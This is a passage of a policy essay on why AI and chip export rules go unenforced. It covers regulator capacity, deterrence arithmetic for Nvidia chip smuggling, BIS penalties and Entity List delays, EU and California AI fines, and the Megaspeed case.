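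*Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, a University of Melbourne article (Chowdhury and Das, 2026), reports that only eight of the 27 member states had formally designated their enforcement bodies for the Act. That count was probably some months old when the article came out in April, and the number has very likely risen. Designation is also easy, because a ministry can name an existing office as its AI authority without giving it any new inspectors.

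### Countries with less money

Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, argue that poorer countries are copying European rules without the institutions behind them. Rwanda approved an AI policy in April 2023 with an estimated cost of $76.5 million over five years. By the end of that year it had raised $1.2 million, less than 2%. That figure doesn't include later funding, but the Responsible AI Office promised in the policy had still not opened three years later.

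Indonesia's 2020 AI strategy called for an ethics council, but the country does not have one. In 2024 the country had a major breach of its national data centre while its police were introducing facial recognition without a legal framework for it.

The article also cites the AGILE Index, which compares AI governance in 40 countries. Middle-income countries score more than 40 percentage points below high-income ones on the capacity to put rules into practice. Chowdhury and Das say the gap is structural and not a matter of political will. The index doesn't measure the cause of the gap, and their own examples support different explanations. Rwanda spent scarce funds on expanding internet access, from 26% of people in 2020 to 62% in 2024, which may well have been a better use of the money than an AI regulator. Indonesia could afford facial recognition, so its failure to set up the council looks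 more like a choice.

When officials lack technical skill, the companies they regulate may supply it. Google, which sells cloud services, committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy. A Google report that recommended putting government services in the cloud also guided the strategy.

Chowdhury and Das prefer one well-funded regulator that starts with two or three sectors to the seven bodies Bangladesh has proposed. This seems like good advice, and it also matters for containment outside these countries. American officers visited Megaspeed with Singaporean authorities, who are unusually capable. If local officials in Indonesia can't inspect a data centre, the job falls to the few American officers in the region.

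### Does capacity follow political will?

Regulators may be short of staff only because governments don't care enough, since governments find the money when they do. The best example is the UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by late 2024 it was testing leading models before their release. BIS is a smaller example. Its enforcement budget grew by 40% in one year once chip smuggling became a political issue.

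The reply is largely right about money, but less so about the rest. The British institute does research, and companies give it access voluntarily. It didn't have to build cases that would stand up in court, and it can't fine a company that refuses access. More funding would not give it that power. An enforcement agency also needs experience that a government can't buy quickly, such as knowing which freight companies have lied before. BIS can replace 50 people within a year or two, but the new staff won't know what their predecessors knew.

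Even an agency with enough investigators can't enforce its rules if their superiors won't let them act. *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, a CBS News report, cites sources who said BIS investigators grew so frustrated with interference in chip cases that they took some to the FBI. Lutnick's spokesman says any claim that Lutnick interfered is completely false.

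### Fees, higher pay and outside auditors

Charging the industry would make a regulator less dependent on yearly budgets. The US patent office, which is funded by the same House bill as BIS, is expected to cover its whole $5.16 billion budget with fees. American law forbids BIS to charge for licence applications, so Congress would have to change that law. A fee of $1,000 on each of the 30,500 applications in 2025 would have raised about $30 million, a quarter of the 2026 enforcement budget.

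Licence fees would make honest exporters pay for the search for smugglers, who don't apply for licences. BIS would also earn more by handling more exports, a bad incentive for an agency that sometimes has to refuse them. A yearly levy on the largest firms avoids this. The EU already charges the biggest online platforms such a levy to pay for supervising them under the Digital Services Act, its law on online content. It could do the same for makers of the most capable AI models.

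Higher pay would help regulators most in hiring people with technical skills. A government can't match AI companies' pay, but it doesn't have to if people want the work for other reasons, as the British institute's recruits evidently did. The Securities and Exchange Commission has been allowed to pay more than the ordinary federal scale since 2002. But higher pay does little to prevent sudden departures when people leave because they can't do their jobs.

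Outside auditors could add staff and skill, and they can work inside a company under a duty of confidentiality. But the company usually chooses and pays them, which makes them less independent. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just under the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

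AI audits would be harder, because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, and few people outside the companies know how to test one. But the AI Office or California could already copy Gujarat's rules for paying and assigning auditors. They would still need some skilled staff of their own to repeat a share of the tests, since the auditors in Gujarat knew that somebody might check their work.

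## Penalties and when they deter

A company that knows inspectors may catch it can still decide to break a rule if the likely penalty is smaller than what it would earn.

### Becker's condition

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as a choice in which people compare what a crime brings in with what it is likely to cost them. If *G* is the gain from a breach, *F* the fine and *p* the chance of having to pay it, the fine deters when

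p × F > G

If a company would gain $100,000 from a breach and has a one-in-ten chance of being fined, the fine must exceed $1 million to deter it. The tariff model of treaty punishment did not include this probability, *p*, because each state in the model was certain to notice when the other cheated.

Under the formula, doubling the fine deters people as much as doubling the chance of catching them, and it costs a government almost nothing, while catching more violators takes more inspectors. A poor agency could therefore catch very few violators and impose fines large enough to ruin them. But a violator can't pay more than it owns, and people may not respond equally to the size of the fine and the chance of being caught. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts thought the likelihood of punishment mattered more than its size. In his model, this is true when offenders enjoy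 taking risks.

Research on ordinary crime mostly supports the courts. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed it in 2013 and found much better evidence that likely capture deters crime than that long sentences do. Michael Mueller-Smith found that long prison terms often turn people into career criminals, according to the University of Michigan Population Studies Center's *Mueller-Smith’s work contradicts Becker’s theory* (2015). That finding is about how prison affects people afterwards and has little bearing on corporate fines.

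The evidence on the speed of punishment is more mixed. In Hawaii, a judge began jailing people on probation for a few days immediately after any failed drug test. In a randomised trial, people in this programme were 55% less likely to be arrested for a new crime within a year than people on ordinary probation. A later trial at four sites elsewhere in the United States found no such benefit overall. These studies also concern individuals, many of them addicted to drugs, whereas a company with a legal department probably behaves more as Becker's formula predicts.

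Delay makes a fine cost such a company less. If the company can earn 10% a year on its money, a $1 million fine due in five years costs it about $620,000 today. BIS usually takes four or five years over a big case.

### The smuggler's calculation

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese dealers were selling racks of restricted Nvidia chips for about $489,000 each, roughly 50% above the US price of similar products (PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*). If the legal price of a shipment is *V*, the gain from smuggling it is about 0.5*V*, or $163,000 a rack.

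Peters told Congress that the maximum civil fine under American export law is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For any shipment worth more than about $187,000, the maximum is therefore 2*V*. The table compares this with a maximum of 4*V*.

| Chance of paying | Expected fine if the maximum is 2*V* | Expected fine if the maximum is 4*V* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2*V* | 0.4*V* |
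| 12.5% | 0.25*V* | 0.5*V* |
| 25% | 0.5*V* | 1.0*V* |

At a 25% chance of paying the present maximum, the expected fine equals the gain, so a smuggler who cares only about the average result would be indifferent. At a 10% chance, smuggling is very profitable, and it would still be profitable if the fine were 4*V*. The fine would have to exceed 5*V* to deter this smuggler.

Epoch AI based its assumed 25% detection rate for smuggled chips on other kinds of crime, so the point at which the expected fine equals the gain is only a rough estimate. Agencies also don't fine everyone they detect. If half of detected shipments lead to a fine, a 25% detection rate means a 12.5% chance of being fined, and the expected fine falls to half the gain when the fine is four times the gain.

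The table omits several costs that make smuggling less attractive. Smugglers have to pay front companies, freight handlers and document forgers. If this takes 0.2*V*, the gain falls from 0.5*V* to 0.3*V*, and a 15% chance of the present maximum fine of 2*V* cancels it. Courts can also confiscate the proceeds. If a smuggler stands to lose the whole sale price of 1.5*V* as well as paying that fine, a 14% chance of losing both cancels even the original gain of 0.5*V*. Prison is harder to put into the formula, but for a wealthy executive a few years of it may well outweigh all the financial losses.

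Other factors, however, weaken deterrence. A shell company with no assets can ignore a fine of any size, so raising the maximum from 2*V* to 4*V* would not deter it. Also, if stricter enforcement scares off some smugglers, fewer chips reach China, the price there rises, and the remaining smugglers earn more. At a premium of 100%, the present maximum would deter only if the chance of paying it were above 50%.

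Congressman Keith Self (2025) introduced a bill that would raise the maximum fine to four times the value of the transaction, and the alternative figure to $1.2 million. A House committee approved it 44–0 on 22 April 2026 (wtfvote.us, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2025)). Legislation to raise the fines was still pending in September (CSIS, *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026)). The bill is worth passing, but mostly for its effect on established companies, which can pay.

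### What exporters have actually paid

Penalties from BIS cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The 2025 total included $108 million in civil penalties and $216 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in July 2026 that too many companies had seen export controls as "a cost of doing business" and that this had changed dramatically (Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026)).

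Two cases account for about two thirds of the 2025 money. Cadence, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, paid more than $140.6 million, including a $95 million civil penalty, for exporting to a Chinese military university until September 2020 (Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025)). In the other case, a fraud involving helicopter parts for the Philippines, the owner forfeited $70 million. No penalty that the Bureau of Industry and Security listed for fiscal 2025 concerned AI chips, though the courts kept two sentencings secret.

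The largest penalty since then came in February 2026, when Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking machines to China through South Korea without a licence. The penalty was exactly twice the machines' value (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026)). This case also did not involve the chip controls of October 2022, because the company shipped the machines between March 2021 and June 2022.

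BIS seldom goes that far:

| Company | Goods | Value | Civil penalty | Penalty ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Chip-design tools | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 2.1 |
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking machines | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 |
| Exyte | Parts for a chip factory | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.53 |
| Bosch | Sensors and car software | about $72 million | $36 million | 0.5 |
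| GlobalFoundries | Silicon wafers | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 0.03 |

Exyte and Bosch had reported their own breaches. When a company discloses a breach that is not egregious, BIS's guidelines cap the base penalty at half the transaction's value, and LexBlog (2026) infers that BIS applied this cap to Bosch. Mondaq (2026) puts the legal maximum for Exyte at more than $5 million.

The discount makes sense because self-reporting saves investigators years of work. A company that discovers its own breach can pay up to 0.5*V* now, or keep quiet and risk 2*V* later. If it expects the maximum in either case, disclosure is cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is above 25%. A maximum of 4*V* would lower that threshold to 12.5%. This is a better argument for Self's bill than its effect on smugglers. In practice, BIS rarely imposes the maximum for honest mistakes, so the choice is less clear-cut.

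Ordinary exporters also have much less to gain than smugglers, so the same law can deter them even when it fails to deter smugglers. Bosch made about $11.4 million on the sales, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Bosch Becomes First Company to Receive DOJ Declination*, or 16% of their value. A fine of 2*V* deters a company with that margin even if the chance of paying is as low as 8%.

But fines can't deter a company from a breach it doesn't recognise. Applied Materials reportedly reasoned that assembling its machines in Korea made them Korean, which is a test from customs law, not export controls. Prosecutors found Bosch's compliance staff "ill-equipped" to advise on a rule about goods made abroad with American technology. Some of these breaches might not have happened if the staff had known the rules better, so BIS's decision to stop its regular training looks unwise even for deterrence.

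In fiscal 2025 BIS also sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative actions. Only ten of the 53 included a civil penalty, and Cadence's accounted for 88% of the total fined. Many of the others barred airlines or people convicted of smuggling from receiving American goods. Some warnings surely concerned trivial errors, but most of the violations BIS finds do not end in a fine.

The $374,000 alternative can produce penalties out of proportion to the value of the goods. LuminUltra, which makes water-testing equipment, paid $685,051 over a $33,661 sale to Iran, about twenty times the value of the sale. Hallewell Ventures paid $374,474 for sending a Bombardier Global 7500 business jet, a model that costs more than $70 million new, to Russia.

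### The AI chip prosecutions

In AI chip cases, the government has mostly brought criminal charges against individuals. In the largest, the $2.5 billion Supermicro case, prosecutors charged company co-founder Wally Liaw and two associates in March 2026. According to the indictment, they filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Surveillance cameras recorded people using hair dryers to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies. One auditor was out at entertainment paid for by a front company, so a defendant sent him photographs instead (Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*).

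That defendant, a contractor named Willy Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October. He was also accused of lying to a Commerce Department officer who inspected dummy servers in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026)). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

A civil fine of twice $2.5 billion would be $5 billion, which no individual in the case could pay. Deterrence therefore has to come from the threat of up to 20 years in prison, and judges may impose far less. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese citizen to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). This is only one case, the defendant's role may have been small, and the big cases have not yet reached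 sentencing.

In October 2025, Alan Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips (Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and the company a fine of up to twice its gross gain, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. By Becker's condition, a fine of twice the gain deters only if the chance of paying it is above 50%.

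On 1 October 2026 officers arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million through Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia said the case showed that smuggling is "a losing proposition" (NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). That is true for smugglers who go to prison, but whether it is true for the average smuggler depends on how many are never caught.

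Investors can punish a company faster than a court can. Supermicro's shares lost a third of their value the day after the charges became public (Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*). The drop may well persuade other server makers to check their customers more carefully, but this kind of penalty has no effect on a front company whose shares nobody trades.

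### Fines under the AI laws

The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine a maker of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations.

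The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million every ten and a half minutes. Three percent of that revenue is $1.5 billion, but the European ceiling would be somewhat lower because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, when OpenAI was smaller.

Suppose a company could gain $500 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model a month early. A $1.5 billion fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above one in three, but a $1 million fine would not deter it even if payment were certain. The Attorney General might count many violations in one episode, but at $1 million each, he would need 500 to match the gain.

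SB 53's penalties mostly enforce duties such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident on time. Meeting these duties costs a large developer little, so a modest fine and some embarrassment may be enough to make it comply. The penalties are poorly suited to influencing the decision that matters most for containment, which is whether to delay a valuable model that fails the company's own safety standard.

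A high maximum penalty does not guarantee high fines. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but the largest so far, €1.2 billion against Meta, was about 1% of the company's turnover. Ireland's regulator opened its inquiry into Meta's transfers of personal data in August 2020 and imposed the fine in May 2023. If the AI Office also takes almost three years, a company could release several generations of models before paying for a breach involving the first.

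### Taking a model off the market

The AI Act also lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a fifth of OpenAI's revenue came from Europe, a withdrawal there would cost the company about $27 million a day and exceed the maximum fine in under eight weeks. The cost would keep growing until the company complied, whereas a company can pay a fine and go on as before.

Italy provides a small example of an order getting results before any fine. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, about twenty months after those changes, and OpenAI appealed. The changes were cheap, though, and a company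 might resist much longer if the regulator wanted it to retrain a model.

Withdrawing a model also punishes its customers. Hospitals, banks and software companies have built products on the leading models and would lose those models overnight through no fault of their own. The AI Office would also need evidence strong enough to survive an immediate court challenge, and it could do little about an open-weight model.

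BIS used a sanction of this kind in April 2018, when it barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken an earlier settlement. Within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then intervened, and by July BIS had lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and $400 million held in reserve against further violations. The ban was short-lived largely because it was severe enough to destroy the company.

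If companies believe that a regulator will never dare to use its strongest sanction, its severity does little to deter them. Threats of narrower orders are more believable. For instance, the AI Office could order a company to stop signing up new customers or to switch off one dangerous feature, while letting existing users keep the service.

### Syria and the vetoes

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes, and inspectors supervised the removal and destruction of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared. The UN Security Council warned that it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force, if Syria did not comply.

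Syria had kept some of its weapons and went on using them. In 2015 the Council set up a team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, to identify who was responsible for the attacks. By October 2016 the team had concluded that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine on three towns. In February 2017 a proposal for sanctions won the nine votes it needed from the Council's fifteen members, but Russia and China vetoed it.

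Less than six weeks later, a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. The team blamed the Syrian government for that attack too. Russia vetoed renewing the team's mandate, and the team closed at the end of 2017.

The treaty's members then gave the OPCW itself the power to name culprits, over Russian and Syrian objections. Its investigators attributed several more attacks to the Syrian air force, including a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. In April 2021, more than seven years after Syria had joined, the members suspended its right to vote in the organisation, the heaviest penalty they imposed on it.

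Some governments acted on their own. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. Western sanctions also hurt Syria's economy. These measures may have discouraged some attacks, but they did not prevent the Douma attack, which came a year after the first strike. Rebels overthrew the Assad government in December 2024, and only then could inspectors begin to search freely for what it had hidden.

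The chance of punishment is the chance that an attack is discovered, multiplied by the chance that the attacker is then identified and the chance that sanctions follow. Suppose inspectors discover 90% of attacks and identify the attacker in 90% of those, but the body that decides on sanctions acts only one time in twenty. The violator then has about a 4% chance of being punished, and even perfect inspections would raise it only to 5%. The chemical weapons inspectors in Syria did their job well, at least once they were allowed to assign blame, but Syria had an ally with a veto on the Security Council. An AI treaty that left punishment to the Council would have no penalty for China or the United States, the two states it most needs to restrain, because each has a veto.

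## Governments that do not enforce their own rules

In the Syrian case, other governments blocked the penalty. A government can also fail to enforce its own law, even though the law is in force and officials have evidence of a breach and the power to act on it.

Some non-enforcement is unavoidable because no agency can pursue every breach. American courts mostly let officials decide which breaches to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court told judges to presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. Decisions about export controls are even harder to challenge, because Congress exempted these controls from most of the law that people normally use to sue federal agencies. Anyone who thinks BIS is holding back can complain to Congress or the press, but can rarely sue.

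### How to tell the reasons apart

A government may leave a rule unenforced because it wants something from another country or because the affected companies have lobbied it. Its agencies may disagree. A new administration may dislike its predecessor's rules, or officials may have concluded that a rule does more harm than good. Officials have an interest in giving that last reason whatever the real one is, so their actions are better evidence of their motives than their statements.

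| Reason for holding back | What officials would probably do |
|---|---|
| Trade aims | Spare one country's companies, and start or stop as talks with that country go well or badly |
| Industry pressure | Spare the companies that lobbied, and enforce similar rules against those that didn't |
| Rival agencies | Argue in public, and act once a different agency takes charge |
| Change of administration | Drop the predecessor's rules soon after taking office |
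| The rule is bad | Publish reasons, treat all companies alike, and repeal or replace the rule promptly |

Several reasons often apply at once. The most useful evidence therefore comes from moments when one circumstance changes and the others stay the same.

The Affiliates Rule is an unusually clear case. Nobody may send controlled American goods to organisations on the BIS Entity List without a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. A listed company can get around this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 30 September 2025 BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later BIS (2025) suspended the rule for a year. In return, Beijing suspended its limits on rare earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). In November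 2026 BIS gave no substantive reason when it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the day the US-China trade truce is due to expire.

Trade is the remaining explanation for the suspension, because the same administration wrote and suspended the rule, which rules out a change of government, and BIS did not say it had found anything wrong with the rule. The bargain may have been a good one, since American carmakers, chipmakers and defence companies need rare earths. But the suspension has benefited every listed company with an unlisted subsidiary.

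### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries by the risk that chips would be diverted or misused. Close allies could buy almost freely, China and other embargoed countries could buy practically nothing, and everyone else could buy up to a limit. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

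Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. Several prominent technology companies had attacked the rule, but other AI companies had supported it.

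By the test in the table, this looks like a change of administration combined with a sincere objection to the rule. The government gave its reasons and exempted everyone. That isn't improper, since voters elect new governments partly to change policy. The delay is harder to defend. Holland & Knight report that the formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement. Procedure can't explain much of the delay, because the exemption that shields export controls from lawsuits also lets BIS change its rules without first asking for public comments. BIS could have repealed the rule in May 2025 and written a replacement later.

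Leaving the Diffusion Rule's text in place caused trouble because, for some chips, the rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad into its own worldwide licensing system. When BIS promised not to enforce that system, an exporter could easily conclude that the 2023 requirement no longer applied either.

Some Chinese AI companies bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report in which one anonymous source put the total in the hundreds of thousands. One such source is weak evidence, but if the number is right, the confusion may have let through about as many chips as Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled.

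On 31 May 2026, BIS published guidance stating that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. National Law Review (2026) describes the misunderstanding as industry-wide and warns that companies may have broken the law inadvertently. Until further notice, BIS let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had, and it pointed exporters to its procedure for self-reporting violations.

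Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls under Biden, called the episode "a HUGE problem". He noted that it was unclear from the guidance whether BIS was enforcing a separate rule requiring TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to check who was behind orders for AI chips. If BIS wasn't, a Chinese company could order chips of its own design from TSMC through a foreign subsidiary.

Not everyone can have been confused, because Mondaq had already reported in May 2025 that the older controls still covered companies anywhere in the world with a Chinese parent. An exporter who asked a competent lawyer would have learned this, so some sellers may have found the ambiguity convenient. But an agency that wants compliance shouldn't make exporters work out which part of a rule it has stopped enforcing. According to National Law Review, the same announcement also contributed to similar confusion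 about renting chips to Chinese companies.

Companies also cannot fully rely on a suspension of enforcement. BIS generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, which is longer than a presidential term, and a later administration might read the announcement more narrowly. A cautious company would therefore have kept complying and lost sales to less cautious rivals.

### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

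By Epoch AI's count, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips when the American government restricted them in April 2025. After American officials reversed the restriction that July, China itself limited imports of the chip.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 chip to selected Chinese customers. The Justice Department announced the same day that it had detained two men over the $160 million Hao Global smuggling scheme, which involved H200s as well as H100s (Savov, in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*). The prosecutor, Nicholas Ganjei, described the chips as "integral to modern military applications". The two announcements don't strictly contradict each other, since licensing lets officials choose the buyers and smuggling does not. Still, Trump's announcement gives defence lawyers a strong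 argument that the offence was not very serious.

BIS turned the announcement into its case-by-case rule on 13 January 2026. Until then, officials had presumed that they would refuse an application to sell such chips to China. Mondaq (2026) sets out the conditions. An exporter must show, among other things, that:

- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips
- the total computing power of the product sent to China and Macau is less than half of what American customers have received
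- the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity they need
- the customer has procedures to keep forbidden users from reaching the chips remotely

A day later Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of these chips unless they were for use in the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so the testing requirement presumably brings them through American customs, where the tariff applies. The tariff on $1 billion of sales would raise $250 million, more than the whole BIS budget for fiscal 2026. BIS doesn't get the money, but the government now has a financial interest in approving exports that it restricts for security reasons.

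Trump defends the sales mainly by arguing that the United States will stay ahead even if China buys older chips, because Nvidia has moved on to its Blackwell chips and plans another generation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants Chinese developers to build on American hardware so that American technology becomes the world's standard. The administration also says that judging each sale separately avoids blocking low-risk trade. Legal sales might reduce smuggling, because a company that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to pay a smuggler's premium. Epoch AI reports that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the H20 became legal again, though it can't tell whether the effect lasted after China limited imports.

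The critics reply that a chip can be useful to an army or an AI laboratory without being the newest. The H200's fast memory makes it very useful for running finished models. The critics also doubt that anyone can hold a buyer in China to its promises. Compliance with the conditions depends on what happens inside Chinese data centres, and BIS approved only about 130 checks a year in China and Hong Kong across all kinds of American exports. The tariff announcement came hours after a congressional committee held a hearing on winning the AI race with China.

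Both sides of this argument usually understate how much the size of the trade matters. The licences cover just 75,000 chips for ten Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. Even if all were H200s, that would be about a ninth of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips, counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent. Sales that small neither tie China to American technology nor help its army much. They would matter far more if Beijing stopped discouraging its companies from buying.

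The government changed the rule, and a licensed sale is not a breach, so none of this is strictly a failure to enforce. But frequent changes make a rule harder to enforce, and senior officials don't always agree on what the policy is. Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* reports that in November 2026 Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. The January rule lets BIS approve the H200, which is above that limit.

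### Thirteen months without a new name

Between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, BIS added nobody to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, reported that by June this was already the longest gap in more than a decade. In 2025 a committee of several departments had approved more than 100 companies for the list, but BIS had not published their names. They included the AI company DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT. Others were due to be listed for supplying drones that Russia had used. Officials had also identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

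Reuters' sources said Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. That fits the timing of the truce over rare earths, which dates from November 2025. When asked, BIS did not answer directly but said it used many enforcement tools every day. Although the sources are anonymous, the empty list is public, and trade explains it better than anything else in the table.

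Delays in listing obscure companies probably do more damage than delays in listing famous ones. American exporters already know to be careful with DeepSeek, but they may never have heard of a parts dealer in Shenzhen, and the list exists partly to warn them about such companies. Congress could require BIS to publish each name within, say, 60 days of the committee's vote or explain the delay to Congress in private. A president could still hold back a listing in exchange for rare earths, but Congress would know about the delay.

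### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose missing chips make up a large part of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, is one example of such a delay. Founded in 2023, it quickly became a major Nvidia customer. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after its own staff found signs of possible diversion during monitoring. It requested records from Nvidia in May 2025 and made the site visit in June, when agents also interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

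In October 2025, Cotton (2025), the Republican senator behind the DNA screening bill, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Megaspeed and warned of diversion through a network of shell companies. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, so more than a third were unaccounted for. The missing chips might have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia hadn't counted, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and follows American export controls.

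A year later BIS still had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. On 13 November 2026 Bessent said on television that Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured listing the company, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Shepardson and Chiacu, in *Bessent blames Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*). Asked whether Congress needed to act, he said the government already had all the powers it needed. Two days later Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of ignoring repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk.

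The Commerce and Justice Departments answered with a joint statement, dated 16 November and posted the next day, in which they confirmed the sequence of events up to the criminal investigation. As Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out, they announced no charges in the statement and did not mention the Entity List. They did say that prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six other investigations into chip smuggling, so the government was enforcing the controls against some people.

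On 23 November, BIS listed Megaspeed and six companies linked to it, seventeen months after the site visit. One of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm. Alibaba calls Apex's listing a mistake and says the company never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Singapore's prime minister said his country's investigation would continue. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged Megaspeed by early December.

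There are innocent reasons to wait. Prosecutors sometimes want a suspect to stay in business and keep cooperating, and a gap in a stock count doesn't prove a crime. But BIS's regulations don't require proof of a crime, only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. After June 2025 there was also no point in keeping the investigation secret from Megaspeed.

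The voting rules may explain how one department could resist several others. According to BIS, Commerce chairs the committee behind the list, and the other members are Defense, Energy, State and, "where appropriate", Treasury. A decision to add a name requires only a majority vote (BIS, 2024). If Treasury takes part, Defense, State and Treasury have three of the five votes. If it doesn't, Defense and State have two of four and need Energy as well. The Trade Representative has no vote. Even after a majority votes to add a company, it may not be listed, as the unpublished names show.

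Axios' sources, quoted by Inquisitr, say Lutnick held back from listing Megaspeed because he feared making the trade war with China worse. They also say Bessent asked Lutnick in the White House why the company wasn't on the list, but Commerce denies that exchange. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia used its influence at the department. It may have, but it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and had little business left to lose from this listing.

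The delay ended on 23 November, when BIS listed an Alibaba subsidiary even though the trade truce was still in force, so trade can't have ruled out a listing altogether. By then, Megaspeed was in the news, senators from both parties were attacking Commerce, and other departments had begun to take over its work. The November rule on remote access was announced as written by, and at the direction of, Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale reads that wording as a sign of the split inside the government. The evidence suggests that Commerce gave great weight to trade and could act alone until the political pressure became too great.

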